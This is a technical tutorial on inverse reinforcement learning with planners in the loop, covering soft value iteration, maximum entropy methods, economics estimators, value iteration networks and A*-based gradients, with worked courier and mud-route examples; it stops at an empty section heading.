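# Inverse Reinforcement Learning with a Differentiable Planner in the Loop

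## What does it mean to learn a reward from demonstrations with a planner in the loop?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function, which gives each state or action a number, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that accumulates as much reward as possible. Writing that function is often the hard part. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a congested freeway. Rewarding the car for matching the speed of the traffic is easy enough, but it also has to keep a safe distance from the cars in front and behind. Balancing these goals by hand takes a lot of trial and error, whereas recordings of people merging already exist.

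Many IRL methods infer a reward from behaviour using a planner, a procedure that takes a reward and returns a policy or a course of action. The learner guesses a reward, plans with it, compares the plan with what the expert did and adjusts the guess. If the planner is differentiable, the learner can compute how the planner's output changes when the reward changes slightly. It can then pass the error in the predicted behaviour back through the planner to adjust the reward.

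### Planning with a reward in hand

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $R(s,a)$, dynamics $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that give the probability of each next state after an action, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they are. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value function is the discounted reward that an agent can expect to collect by following it from a given state:

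$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

Solving the MDP means finding a policy whose value is as high as possible in every state. Value iteration does this by starting from any guess $V_0$ and sweeping over the states again and again:

$$Q_k(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_k(s'), \qquad V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a Q_k(s,a)$$

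Here $Q_k(s,a)$ is the current estimate of the long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ if the agent acts well afterwards. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain that the estimates converge to the optimal values $V^*$ and $Q^*$. The best action in each state is then the one with the highest $Q^*$.

Imagine a courier who drives from a depot to a customer and has two ways to go: three blocks along a main road, or two blocks along a narrow lane. Each main-road block costs 1 and each lane block costs 2 (a cost is a negative reward). The trip always ends, so there is no harm in setting $\gamma = 1$. Starting from zero everywhere, value iteration goes like this:

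| Sweep | Depot | Main road, first junction | Main road, second junction | Lane junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 | −3 | −2 | −1 | −2 |

Each sweep carries costs one block further back from the customer, so the depot's value is correct only after the third sweep. From the depot, the main road is then worth −3 and the lane −4, so the planner returns the main road.

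### Running the problem backwards

Now suppose the learner doesn't know what a lane block costs this courier and has to infer it. The learner has the map, assumes a main-road block costs 1, and has a record of ten trips, eight by the main road and two by the lane.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the general version of this question. The learner is given everything in the MDP except the reward, plus either the expert's whole policy or a finite set of demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. It must find a reward under which that behaviour is optimal. A great many rewards fit, including one that is zero everywhere, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy. To choose among them, they used a heuristic that prefers the reward that most sharply separates the expert's policy from the alternatives.

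An alternative is behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions by supervised learning, without a reward or planning. For the courier, it would learn "at the depot, take the main road 80% of the time". If roadworks then add two blocks to the main road, the clone still takes it on 80% of trips, while a learner that has recovered the costs can plan again on the new map. Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the argument that a slight change in the dynamics can make a policy useless while leaving the reward as good as before. Cloning also suffers from what Gammelli and colleagues describe as covariate shift. Small errors take the clone into states the expert never visited, where it makes larger errors, and so on. Still, cloning is much simpler, and asking the expert to label the states the clone reaches considerably reduces the drift.

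Adversarial imitation is somewhere between the two. A classifier learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the learner uses the classifier's output as a reward, improving until its behaviour is hard to tell from the expert's. This reward depends on the learner's current behaviour, so it need not be a lasting description of the task. Adversarial imitation can still be combined with planning. According to Han, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, the common practice is to learn a reward with IRL and then use it in model predictive control (MPC), which plans a short stretch ahead, carries out the first action and plans again. Their method merges these stages, so the agent plans from the start and improves together with the reward, using demonstrations that contain no recorded actions.

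### Why the expert needs a model

A reward is a hypothesis about the expert's preferences. To infer it from demonstrations, which show only actions, the learner must assume something about how the expert turns preferences into actions. If the courier might be choosing at random, or trying to arrive late, then taking the main road on eight trips out of ten is compatible with any lane cost.

Assuming that the expert is always optimal does not adequately explain the courier's mix of routes. Let $c$ be the cost of a lane block. If $c$ is above 1.5, the main road has the lower total cost, and an optimal courier never takes the lane. If $c$ is below 1.5, an optimal courier never takes the main road. An optimal courier could use both routes only if $c = 1.5$, where their costs tie, and the eight-to-two split would then be a coincidence.

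A more forgiving assumption is the Boltzmann-rational expert, who chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its long-run value:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the expert picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the expert approaches optimality. With $\beta = 1$, the courier takes the main road with probability $1/(1+e^{-(2c-3)})$. Setting this to 0.8 gives $2c - 3 = \ln 4$, or $c \approx 2.19$. The two lane trips, which the optimal-expert model could not explain, now help determine how much worse the lane is. But the estimate depends on the assumed value of $\beta$. With $\beta = 2$, the same ten trips would give $c \approx 1.85$.

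There is more than one way to build such a model, and the choice matters once routes fork more than once. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared the formula above, which spreads probability over actions, with one that spreads it over whole paths in proportion to the exponential of each path's total reward. Take three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. The action model gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each, and the numbers can change for the return trip. The path model gives each route a third. (The courier has a single fork, so here the models agree.)

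They tested both models on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On 7,403 held-out trips, the path model's most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance driven, compared with 77.3% for the action model and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The gain over the action model is small by this measure but larger in probability. The path model's average log probability per route was −6.85, against −7.91 for the action model, so it gave a typical route nearly three times the probability. The path model therefore seems to describe these drivers better, at least for estimating how likely a route is rather than for picking the most likely one.

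As another way to model imperfect experts, *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) treats a robot demonstration as the output of a boundedly rational planner that can err both in choosing steps and in executing the motions that carry them out.

### The loop

With a model of the expert in place, learning proceeds in four steps. For the courier, with $\beta = 1$:

1. Propose a reward. Say the first guess is $c = 1$.
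2. Plan. The lane now costs 2 and the main road 3, so the model predicts the main road on 27% of trips.
3. Compare. The courier actually took it on 80%.
4. Correct. The prediction contains too much lane, so raise $c$.

The process then repeats. At $c = 2$ the prediction is 73%, and near $c = 2.19$ it reaches 80%, leaving no mismatch to correct. Methods differ in what they compare (single actions, whole routes, or totals such as miles of each road type) and in how they compute a correction from the mismatch.

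Planning is the computationally demanding step because every correction to the reward requires solving the planning problem again. This would take little time with four junctions, but the Pittsburgh road network has over 300,000 states and 900,000 actions.

The learner may not need any information about how the planner works. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, learn costs using the planner as a black box that takes in costs and returns a route. Ratliff and colleagues note that any planner that minimises the cost of a path will do, including A* and Dijkstra's algorithm. The planner can be a black box because the cost of a route is the sum of the costs of its blocks. If the planner returns the lane and the expert took the main road, the learner can work out which costs to raise by counting the blocks on each route.

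Differentiating the planner shows how much the predicted behaviour changes when $c$ rises slightly. At $c = 1$ the probability of taking the main road rises at a rate of about 0.39 per unit of cost, so adding 0.1 to $c$ raises it by roughly four percentage points. The learner needs this rate if the cost comes from a neural network that reads, for example, an overhead image. Backpropagation, the usual method for training neural networks, can then carry the error from the predicted action back through the planner to the network's weights. A planner that returns only the lowest-cost route gives no such signal, because it returns the lane for every $c$ below 1.5 and the main road for every $c$ above it. The rate of change is therefore zero everywhere except at 1.5, where it is undefined.

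Differentiating through the planner therefore allows more freedom in the form of the reward and in the choice of what to compare, but it requires a planner built from smooth or nearly smooth operations. When the reward is a weighted sum of road features on a known map, it is not clear that the added freedom justifies this requirement.

### From apprenticeship learning to value iteration networks

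The main ideas developed over about twelve years. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and looked for a policy that collects the same feature totals as the expert. Such a policy performs about as well as the expert under the true reward, even if the learner never recovers that reward. Maximum margin planning (2006), first applied to route planning for outdoor robots, looks for costs under which the expert's behaviour beats the alternatives by a margin, with a larger margin for alternatives that differ more. Maximum entropy IRL (2008) replaced the margin with a probability for every path, which works better with noisy demonstrations. These methods mostly relied on hand-picked features, a limit that *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) addressed with neural-network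 rewards. Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, then built value iteration itself out of neural-network layers, so that ordinary backpropagation could train whatever feeds the planner. They distinguished their work from IRL, arguing that IRL methods require known dynamics and a value iteration network (VIN) does not. Others later combined the two. For example, Rover-IRL, cited in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* (2024), applies a soft version of the network to IRL for planetary rovers.

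### Exact planning, approximate planning and learned dynamics

That disagreement over dynamics matters a good deal, because what a learned reward means depends on what the learner already knows.

With exact planning, the learner knows the dynamics and solves the planning problem completely. Any remaining mismatch with the demonstrations then comes from the reward, the model of the expert or sampling error from having few demonstrations. Arora and Doshi describe this as the classical setup, with fully known transition probabilities, and the courier example with its four junctions fits it.

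With approximate planning, the learner still knows the dynamics but simplifies the computation, for instance by stopping value iteration early or looking only a few steps ahead. This is common even in careful work. For speed, Ziebart and colleagues fitted their taxi model over a limited set of reasonably good routes instead of all possible ones. The planner's errors can then distort the learned reward. If the learner stops after two sweeps, the main road appears to cost 2 from the depot instead of 3, and the lane cost that reproduces the ten trips drops from 2.19 to 1.69. With that lane cost, an exact planner predicts the main road on only 60% of trips.

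With learned dynamics, the learner fits the planner's model of the world along with the reward. *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021) explains that the same error signal can train both in a VIN because every operation in value iteration is differentiable or nearly so. Tamar and colleagues note that the rewards and transitions inside their network need not be the true ones, as long as planning with them yields good actions. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026), a recent robotics example, adds a learned value function. Its planner samples many candidate action sequences, runs them through learned dynamics, scores them with the learned reward and value function, and forms its plan from the best few.

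Errors in the learned reward and the learned dynamics can now offset each other. The courier's ten trips fix the total cost of the lane at about 4.39. Two blocks at 2.19 each give that total, and so do three blocks at 1.46 each. A learner that has to infer both the lane's length and its cost per block cannot distinguish between these using only the courier's choice of route.

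## How do demonstrations change the reward estimate?

The learner corrects its reward estimate by comparing the planner's predictions with the demonstrations. The size of each correction follows from an assumption about how the expert chooses actions.

### Planning with a soft maximum

With ordinary value iteration, a single imperfect choice by the expert would rule out a reward altogether. Soft value iteration avoids this by replacing the maximum with a log-sum-exp. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive these equations for a reward $R_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$:

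$$Q_\theta(s,a) = R_\theta(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_\theta(s'), \qquad V_\theta(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q_\theta(s,a)}$$

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = e^{Q_\theta(s,a) - V_\theta(s)}$$

Subtracting $V_\theta(s)$ makes the action probabilities sum to 1. The temperature, which is the inverse of $\beta$ in the Boltzmann formula, is 1 here.

The soft value of a state is at least as high as the value of its best action. If a state has two actions worth −3 each, its soft value is $-3 + \ln 2$, or about −2.31. The extra $\ln 2$ comes from the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its choices are. The soft policy maximises expected reward plus entropy, which is why the method built on it is called maximum causal entropy IRL.

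The Boltzmann formula in the previous section used $Q^*$, the value of acting perfectly after the current choice, so it describes an expert who can err now but not later. With soft values, the expert is equally fallible at every later step. This changes the predictions when routes fork more than once. In the earlier example of three equally good routes, soft values add $\ln 2$ to the value of the stretch that two of them share. The expert therefore takes that stretch with probability two thirds, and each route has probability one third.

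### From likelihood to a gap in counts

The learner looks for the $\theta$ that makes the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible. Averaged over the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$, the log-likelihood is:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

With $\gamma = 1$, this is the ordinary log-likelihood. Gleave and Toyer include the factor $\gamma^t$, which gives later actions less weight, so that the next steps of the derivation also work with discounting.

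Since $\log \pi_\theta = Q_\theta - V_\theta$, each term of the sum equals the reward at that step, plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the present one. If the demonstrations follow the planner's dynamics, the value added at one step cancels the value subtracted at the next. Only the value of the starting state survives:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_\theta(s_t,a_t)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[V_\theta(s_0)\right]$$

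So a reward fits well if it makes the expert's path look good without making everything else look good too.

The learner then differentiates both terms. The first is simple. For the second, the derivative of a log-sum-exp is a weighted average of the derivatives of its inputs, and the weights are the policy's own action probabilities. Applying this at every step gives the average derivative of the reward along the paths that the policy would take:

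$$\nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla_\theta R_\theta(s_t,a_t)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla_\theta R_\theta(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The reward is often a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties such as the number of mud cells crossed. The gradient for each weight is then the expert's average total for that feature minus the policy's.

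The learner adds up the demonstrations to get the expert's totals. Ziebart and colleagues compute the policy's totals in two passes. The first plans backward from the goal. The second starts from the initial state, spreads probability forward over later states according to the policy and the dynamics, and adds up the expected visits.

This formula gives the exact derivative of the likelihood through the planner without differentiating through the planner's iterations. It depends on pairing this planner with this likelihood. With another planner or error measure, the learner generally has to compute derivatives through the planner another way.

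When actions have random outcomes, the cancellation is only approximate because a finite set of demonstrations won't match the dynamics exactly. Ziebart and colleagues note that with deterministic dynamics and a weighted sum of features, the problem is convex, so gradient steps cannot get stuck at a local optimum that isn't global. A neural-network reward loses both that guarantee and the maximum-entropy justification, although Gleave and Toyer report that the same gradient still appears to work well in practice.

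### A worked example with mud

Suppose two routes lead to a goal. The short route crosses one mud cell with unknown cost $m$. The detour crosses three road cells, which cost 1 each. The goal is worth 0, and there is no discounting. Eight of ten experts take the detour.

The mud route has reward $-m$ and the detour has reward $-3$, so the model predicts mud with probability $1/(1+e^{m-3})$. Because $m$ is subtracted from the reward, the slope of the mean log-likelihood with respect to $m$ is the predicted share of mud trips minus the observed share of 0.2.

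| Mud cost $m$ | Predicted probability of mud | Slope | Mean log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | +0.681 | −1.727 |
| 2 | 0.731 | +0.531 | −1.113 |
| 3 | 0.500 | +0.300 | −0.693 |
| 4 | 0.269 | +0.069 | −0.513 |
| 4.386 | 0.200 | 0 | −0.500 |
| 5 | 0.119 | −0.081 | −0.527 |

At $m = 1$ the model predicts far too much mud, so the learner raises the mud cost $m$. The slope reaches zero at $m = 3 + \ln 4 \approx 4.386$, which matches the total for the lane calculated from the courier's ten trips.

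Ten demonstrations don't determine this number very precisely. The estimate would be 5.20 if one more expert had taken the detour and 3.85 if one fewer had. If all ten had taken it, the likelihood would keep rising with $m$ and there would be no best estimate.

If the detour is lengthened to five cells, the planner with $m = 4.386$ predicts mud with probability 0.649, because mud now carries a smaller penalty than the detour. A cloned policy still chooses mud with probability 0.2. But the planner's prediction depends on the assumed temperature. At a temperature of 2, the same ten choices give $m \approx 5.77$ and a mud probability of 0.40 with the longer detour.

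### When the 2008 trajectory model agrees

The 2008 path model of Ziebart and colleagues agrees exactly with the action model above when the starting state is fixed and each action has only one possible outcome. Multiplying the action probabilities along a path cancels the intermediate values and leaves $e^{\text{total reward}}/e^{V_\theta(s_0)}$, which is the path formula. The mud map and the Pittsburgh road network both meet these conditions.

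The models differ when outcomes are random. In that case, the 2008 model multiplies each path's exponentiated reward by the probability of its outcomes. Ziebart and colleagues presented this as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer show that it can make the model predict a risk-seeking expert, because a path with a high enough reward gets a high probability even if completing it takes luck.

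Suppose that crossing the mud costs nothing half the time and 10 the other half, when the agent gets stuck. The average cost is 5, compared with 3 for the detour. The action model predicts that 12% of experts cross the mud, and the path model predicts 91%. If 12% of real experts crossed, a learner using the path model could not match that rate by raising the cost of getting stuck, because even an infinite cost leaves the prediction at 91%.

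Ziebart proposed causal entropy in 2010 to fix this. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), causal entropy removes the older model's bonus for randomness in the environment and makes each action depend only on states up to that moment.

### Feature matching and maximum margin

Feature matching, the approach of Abbeel and Ng, requires a policy with the expert's average feature totals, here 0.2 mud cells and 2.4 road cells per trip. Such a policy does as well as the expert, but matching doesn't determine a unique reward. A planner that returns one best route collects either one mud cell or three road cells, so the learner has to mix the two routes to match the averages. On a larger map, many mixtures give the same totals. Maximum causal entropy IRL chooses the most random policy that matches. Gleave and Toyer show that solving this problem leads to soft value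 iteration, where the reward weights are the multipliers that enforce the match. With a linear reward, matching features at maximum entropy is therefore equivalent to maximising the likelihood.

Maximum margin planning also compares feature counts, but between the expert and a single rival plan. Ratliff and colleagues find the rival by running the planner on an altered cost map that adds a bonus wherever a plan departs from the demonstration. The learner then shifts the weights in favour of the expert's features and against the rival's. Suppose the required margin is the number of cells that the rival visits and the expert did not. A detour demonstration then requires $m$ to be at least 4, which is the detour's cost plus a margin of 1. A mud demonstration requires $m$ to be 0 or less. With an unsquared penalty and no regularisation, the best compromise is $m = 4$, whether six, eight or nine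 of the ten experts took the detour. The estimate depends on the chosen margin and on which route has the majority, but not on the size of the majority. With the squared penalty that Ratliff and colleagues used in their experiments, the size of the majority also affects the estimate. Ziebart and colleagues criticised the method because it works poorly when no single reward makes the demonstrations clearly better than every alternative. On their taxi data it matched 75.3% of the distance driven, 3.5 percentage points less than the path model.

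### The same estimator in economics

Economists arrived at the same structure independently. Their dynamic discrete choice models describe people who repeatedly choose among a few options, with each choice affecting later ones. Rust developed a standard way to estimate these models, the nested fixed-point algorithm, in the 1980s, and Rawat and Rust (2026) describe it in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

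In these models the agent always takes the best action, but every action comes with a shock, a temporary gain or loss that the agent sees and the researcher does not. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the expected value of the best option is exactly a log-sum-exp, and the choices the researcher sees follow exactly the soft policy above. At $m = 4.386$ the detour is better by 1.386 before shocks, but the shocks outweigh this advantage 20% of the time.

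The algorithm's outer loop searches for the reward parameters that make the demonstrations most likely. For each setting it tries, an inner loop solves the soft value equations. The solution is a fixed point, meaning that another sweep would leave it unchanged. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, prove that with a linear reward this algorithm has the same policy and gradient as maximum causal entropy IRL.

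The two fields interpret the randomness differently. Gleave and Toyer treat departures from the best route as random mistakes. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why people would care about the entropy of their own policies, and instead attribute the randomness to factors the researcher cannot see. The ten choices fit both accounts equally well, but the difference could matter to someone building a robot from the estimate. If the two mud trips were mistakes, the robot should always take the detour. But if those drivers had good reasons that the researcher couldn't see, always taking the detour may sometimes be the wrong choice.

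Both versions have to solve the inner loop before each update of the outer loop. Newton's method does this in few iterations, but Rawat and Rust say the work per iteration is on the order of the number of states cubed, which is about a trillion operations for 10,000 states. Another method, MPEC, treats the values as extra unknowns and imposes the value equations as constraints, so the learner doesn't have to solve them at every trial. Its proponents reported large gains in speed. Rawat and Rust attribute those gains to a slow inner solver in the comparison and say that with Newton's method the two approaches take roughly the same time.

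### Estimating without an inner planner

The learner needs the planner to predict how the expert will act later, but the demonstrations already contain information about that. Hotz and Miller used this in 1993 to build the conditional choice probability method. The researcher first estimates the expert's policy, for example from action frequencies, then computes once the feature totals that follow each action under that policy, along with a correction for the shocks. With a linear reward, the action values for any weights are a weighted sum of these totals plus the correction, so fitting the weights requires no further planning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* (2017) is an early use of this approach in machine learning. Nested pseudo-likelihood refines the method by replacing the estimated policy with the fitted one and repeating the procedure a few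 times. It converges to the nested fixed-point answer if the first estimate is close enough.

Sanghvi and colleagues compared these methods on simulated tasks. On a grid of 64 by 64 cells, training took 10,699 seconds with full planning, 341 with nested pseudo-likelihood and 104 with conditional choice probabilities. Training with conditional choice probabilities was 13 to 103 times faster than with full planning across their five settings.

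With many demonstrations, all three methods recovered similar rewards. With few, full planning did better on an obstacle course where three features (path, obstacle and goal) described every cell. Full planning needs only feature totals from the demonstrations, and a few trajectories are enough to estimate them. The faster methods need the expert's policy in every state, including those the expert rarely visited. Full planning lost this advantage on a mountain-car task where each state had its own feature, and all the methods did poorly until they had about 400 trajectories. Full planning therefore seems worth the extra computation mainly when demonstrations are scarce and states share features.

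Van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, remove the inner planner and drop the requirement that the reward be a weighted sum of features. They start from the fact that the logarithm of the expert's policy, $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, is a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly. Its exponentials sum to 1 over the actions in every state, so every soft value is $\log 1 = 0$ and the soft policy is exactly $\pi$. Behavioural cloning therefore yields a reward, and the remaining problem is to choose among the many rewards that fit equally well.

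To make that choice, the researcher supplies a normalisation: a reference policy $\mu$ and a function $g(s)$ that fixes the average reward under $\mu$ in each state. In the simplest case, $\mu$ always picks one "anchor" action whose reward the researcher already knows. The method, GenPQR, then has three steps:

1. Fit a classifier that predicts the expert's actions, and take the logarithm of its probabilities.
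2. Solve the linear equation $Q(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) - g(s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{a'} \mu(a' \mid s')\, Q(s',a')\right]$ by repeated regression on the recorded transitions.
3. Compute the reward $R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{a'} \mu(a' \mid s)\, Q(s,a') + g(s)$.

In the mud example, the anchor action can be the whole detour, which has a known reward of −3. The reward for mud is then $\ln 0.2 - \ln 0.8 - 3 = -4.386$. This matches the likelihood estimate, and calculating it requires no search.

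The second step contains no hard or soft maximum, so it evaluates a given policy without optimising it. The regressions use observed next states, so they don't require known dynamics. Changing the normalisation later only requires repeating the last two steps.

GenPQR relies on several assumptions. The expert must follow the soft policy with a known temperature, because choices alone determine the reward only up to that scale. The expert must also try every action sometimes, and the data must cover the states that the reference policy would visit. Van der Laan and colleagues prove an error bound in which the effect of errors in the estimated policy grows with $1/\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is a lower bound on the true and estimated action probabilities. Learning from a nearly perfect expert is therefore difficult, because it rarely takes poor actions and $p$ is small. Lowering $p$ from 0.1 to 0.001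 multiplies the $1/\sqrt{p}$ factor by ten.

The normalisation is probably the weakest point. Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor still reproduces the observed policy perfectly but may give wrong predictions when the environment changes. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the choice of normalisation doesn't matter for comparing policies under the same dynamics and discount factor, where even using $\log \pi$ as the reward gives the right differences in value.

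The GenPQR experiments compare it with DeepPQR, an earlier method that depends on a single anchor action. As the number of actions rose from 5 to 40, observations of the anchor action fell from about 6,400 to 800. DeepPQR's mean squared error in the reward climbed above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. The gap was small, at 0.70 against 0.60, when the anchor action was common and data were plentiful. The anchor's assumed reward is correct by construction in these simulations, so they don't measure the error that a wrong assumption would cause. They also don't compare GenPQR with a learner that plans at every step.

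## How can gradients pass through a planner?

Without the shortcut that reduced the likelihood gradient to a gap in counts, the learner has to work out how the planner's output responds to a change in the reward. If $L$ is now an error to minimise, such as the negative log-likelihood, the chain rule splits its gradient into three factors:

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial(\text{plan})}\cdot\frac{\partial(\text{plan})}{\partial(\text{reward})}\cdot\frac{\partial(\text{reward})}{\partial\theta}$$

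The first factor usually has a simple formula, and ordinary backpropagation through the reward network gives the last. The middle factor is harder to compute because a planner is an algorithm full of loops and comparisons.

Whether the middle factor is informative depends on what the planner outputs. The courier's best route has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. But if the lane costs $c$ per block, the best trip that begins down the lane costs $2c$, which has a derivative of 2 whatever $c$ is. A planner that outputs such a value for every action therefore provides a useful gradient, even if it uses a hard maximum internally. A softmax can then turn the values into action probabilities, which the learner compares with the demonstrations.

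### Unrolling value iteration

Unrolling means differentiating through every iteration the planner performed. The VIN makes this easy by writing value iteration as the layers of a convolutional network, the kind of network commonly used on images. A convolution computes each output pixel as a weighted sum of the input pixels around it. Value iteration on a grid map does much the same, since the value of moving right depends on the reward nearby and on the value of the cell to the right. Tamar and colleagues build the planner like this:

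1. A network reads the observation, such as an image of the map, and outputs a reward for every cell.
2. A convolution combines these rewards with the current values. It has one output channel per action, and each channel holds the $Q$ values of that action.
3. In every cell, a max-pooling step keeps the largest value across the action channels. (In image networks, max-pooling normally compares neighbouring pixels.)
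4. The network stacks the new values with the rewards and repeats steps 2 and 3, for $K$ rounds in all, with the same weights in each round.
5. It picks out the $Q$ values at the agent's current cell, and a final layer turns them into action probabilities.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to:

$$Q_a(i,j) = \sum_{i',j'} \Big[ W^R_a(i',j')\,R(i-i',j-j') + W^V_a(i',j')\,V(i-i',j-j') \Big], \qquad V(i,j) = \max_a Q_a(i,j)$$

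The weights $W^V_a$ correspond to the discounted transition probabilities. For the action "move right" in a deterministic grid, they would be $\gamma$ for the cell to the right and zero elsewhere.

Training backpropagates the error in the predicted action through all $K$ rounds. At each maximum, the gradient passes only through the highest-valued action, so it follows the route the planner currently ranks best.

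The number of rounds affects the gradient as well as the values. After one round, the estimated value of the courier's lane from the depot is $-c$, because the planner has counted only one block, and the slope with respect to $c$ is −1. After two rounds the value is $-2c$ and the slope is −2, which is correct. Tamar and colleagues chose the number of rounds, $K$, in proportion to the size of the map so that information about the goal could reach every cell. Their reinforcement learning experiments used 10 rounds for 8 by 8 maps and 20 for 16 by 16.

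Unrolling needs a lot of memory because backpropagation uses the intermediate results of every round. A 64 by 64 grid with four actions has 16,384 action values per round. With 128 rounds and a batch of 64 maps, storing them all takes about half a gigabyte. Doubling the map's side length multiplies the memory by eight, since the map has four times as many cells and needs twice as many rounds.

Another limitation is that the convolution applies the same weights in every cell, so it can't represent a wall blocking movement. Tamar and colleagues found that the network planned successfully anyway, because it learned a very negative reward at obstacles. This works for choosing actions but makes the reward harder to interpret, since a large penalty on a cell could mean either that the expert dislikes it or that nobody can enter it.

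### Reading the gradient off the best path

Value iteration updates every cell in every round, including cells that no sensible route would cross. In *Inverse reinforcement learning for autonomous navigation via differentiable semantic mapping and planning*, Wang, Dhiman and Atanasov (2020) instead use A*, which searches only the promising part of the map. Their method requires known, deterministic dynamics and nonnegative costs, and it assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert with temperature $\alpha$. Because the method works with costs, $Q(x,u)$ is now the cost-to-go, the lowest total cost of any path to the goal that begins with action $u$ in state $x$.

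The search runs backwards from the goal. It keeps a list of candidate cells, each with the lowest cost to the goal found so far. At each step, it picks the cell with the smallest sum of this cost and an optimistic estimate of the cost of getting there from the agent. It then fixes that cell's cost and updates the cells that lead into it. The search stops once it has fixed the cost of every cell next to the agent. A single search therefore gives the exact cost-to-go of every available action, whereas an ordinary forward search would return only the best path.

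The gradient follows from writing the cost-to-go as a minimum over paths $\tau$:

$$Q(x,u) = \min_{\tau} \sum_{x',u'} c(x',u')\,\mu_\tau(x',u')$$

The number $\mu_\tau(x',u')$ counts how often the path takes action $u'$ in state $x'$. A small change in one cost leaves the best path $\tau^*$ as it was, so $Q$ changes in proportion to the count:

$$\frac{\partial Q(x,u)}{\partial c(x',u')} = \mu_{\tau^*}(x',u')$$

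For the courier's lane, the count is two blocks, which gives the slope of 2 found earlier. If two paths tie for best, the derivative doesn't exist, but the learner can use the counts from either path as a subgradient, a substitute for the derivative at a kink. Unrolled value iteration with a hard maximum gives the same counts once $K$ is large enough, but it has to store every round. After running A*, the learner only has to trace each best path to the goal.

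For one demonstrated action $u^*$ in state $x$, the whole gradient is:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{1}{\alpha} \sum_{u} \Big( \mathbb{1}[u = u^*] - \pi(u \mid x) \Big) \sum_{(x',u') \in \tau^*_u} \frac{\partial c(x',u')}{\partial \theta}$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[u = u^*]$ is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the others, and $\tau^*_u$ is the best path that begins with $u$. (Wang and colleagues print this formula with the opposite sign, which would make the expert's choices more expensive.)

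For the courier with $c = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the model predicts the lane with probability 0.73. If the demonstration takes the main road, the gradient with respect to $c$ is $-0.73 \times 2 = -1.46$, so gradient descent raises $c$. If it takes the lane, the gradient is $0.27 \times 2 = 0.54$, so gradient descent lowers $c$. The average gradient over the ten trips is −1.06 at $c = 1$ and reaches zero at $c \approx 2.19$, the same estimate as before.

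Costs that are not on any of these best paths receive no direct correction. In practice, a neural network computes the costs from features such as terrain type, so correcting the cost of one patch of lava also changes the cost of lava elsewhere.

On a 64 by 64 grid, Wang and colleagues' A*-based method took 3.1 milliseconds to predict one action, compared with 19.7 for a maximum entropy method that runs value iteration over the full grid. On a 16 by 16 grid, the times were 2.7 and 5.8 milliseconds. With sixteen times as many cells, the A* method took about 15% longer, while the value iteration method took more than three times as long. These times are for choosing actions after training, so they don't show how much faster the gradient calculation is. The A* method also predicted the expert's actions more accurately on the larger grid (95.2% against 92.5%). But the methods differ in how they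 represent the map and model the expert, so the planner may not be the reason for the higher accuracy.

The speed depends on the hard minimum. An expert who follows soft values has some chance of taking every path, so the best path alone wouldn't give the right gradient.

### When the planner returns only a route

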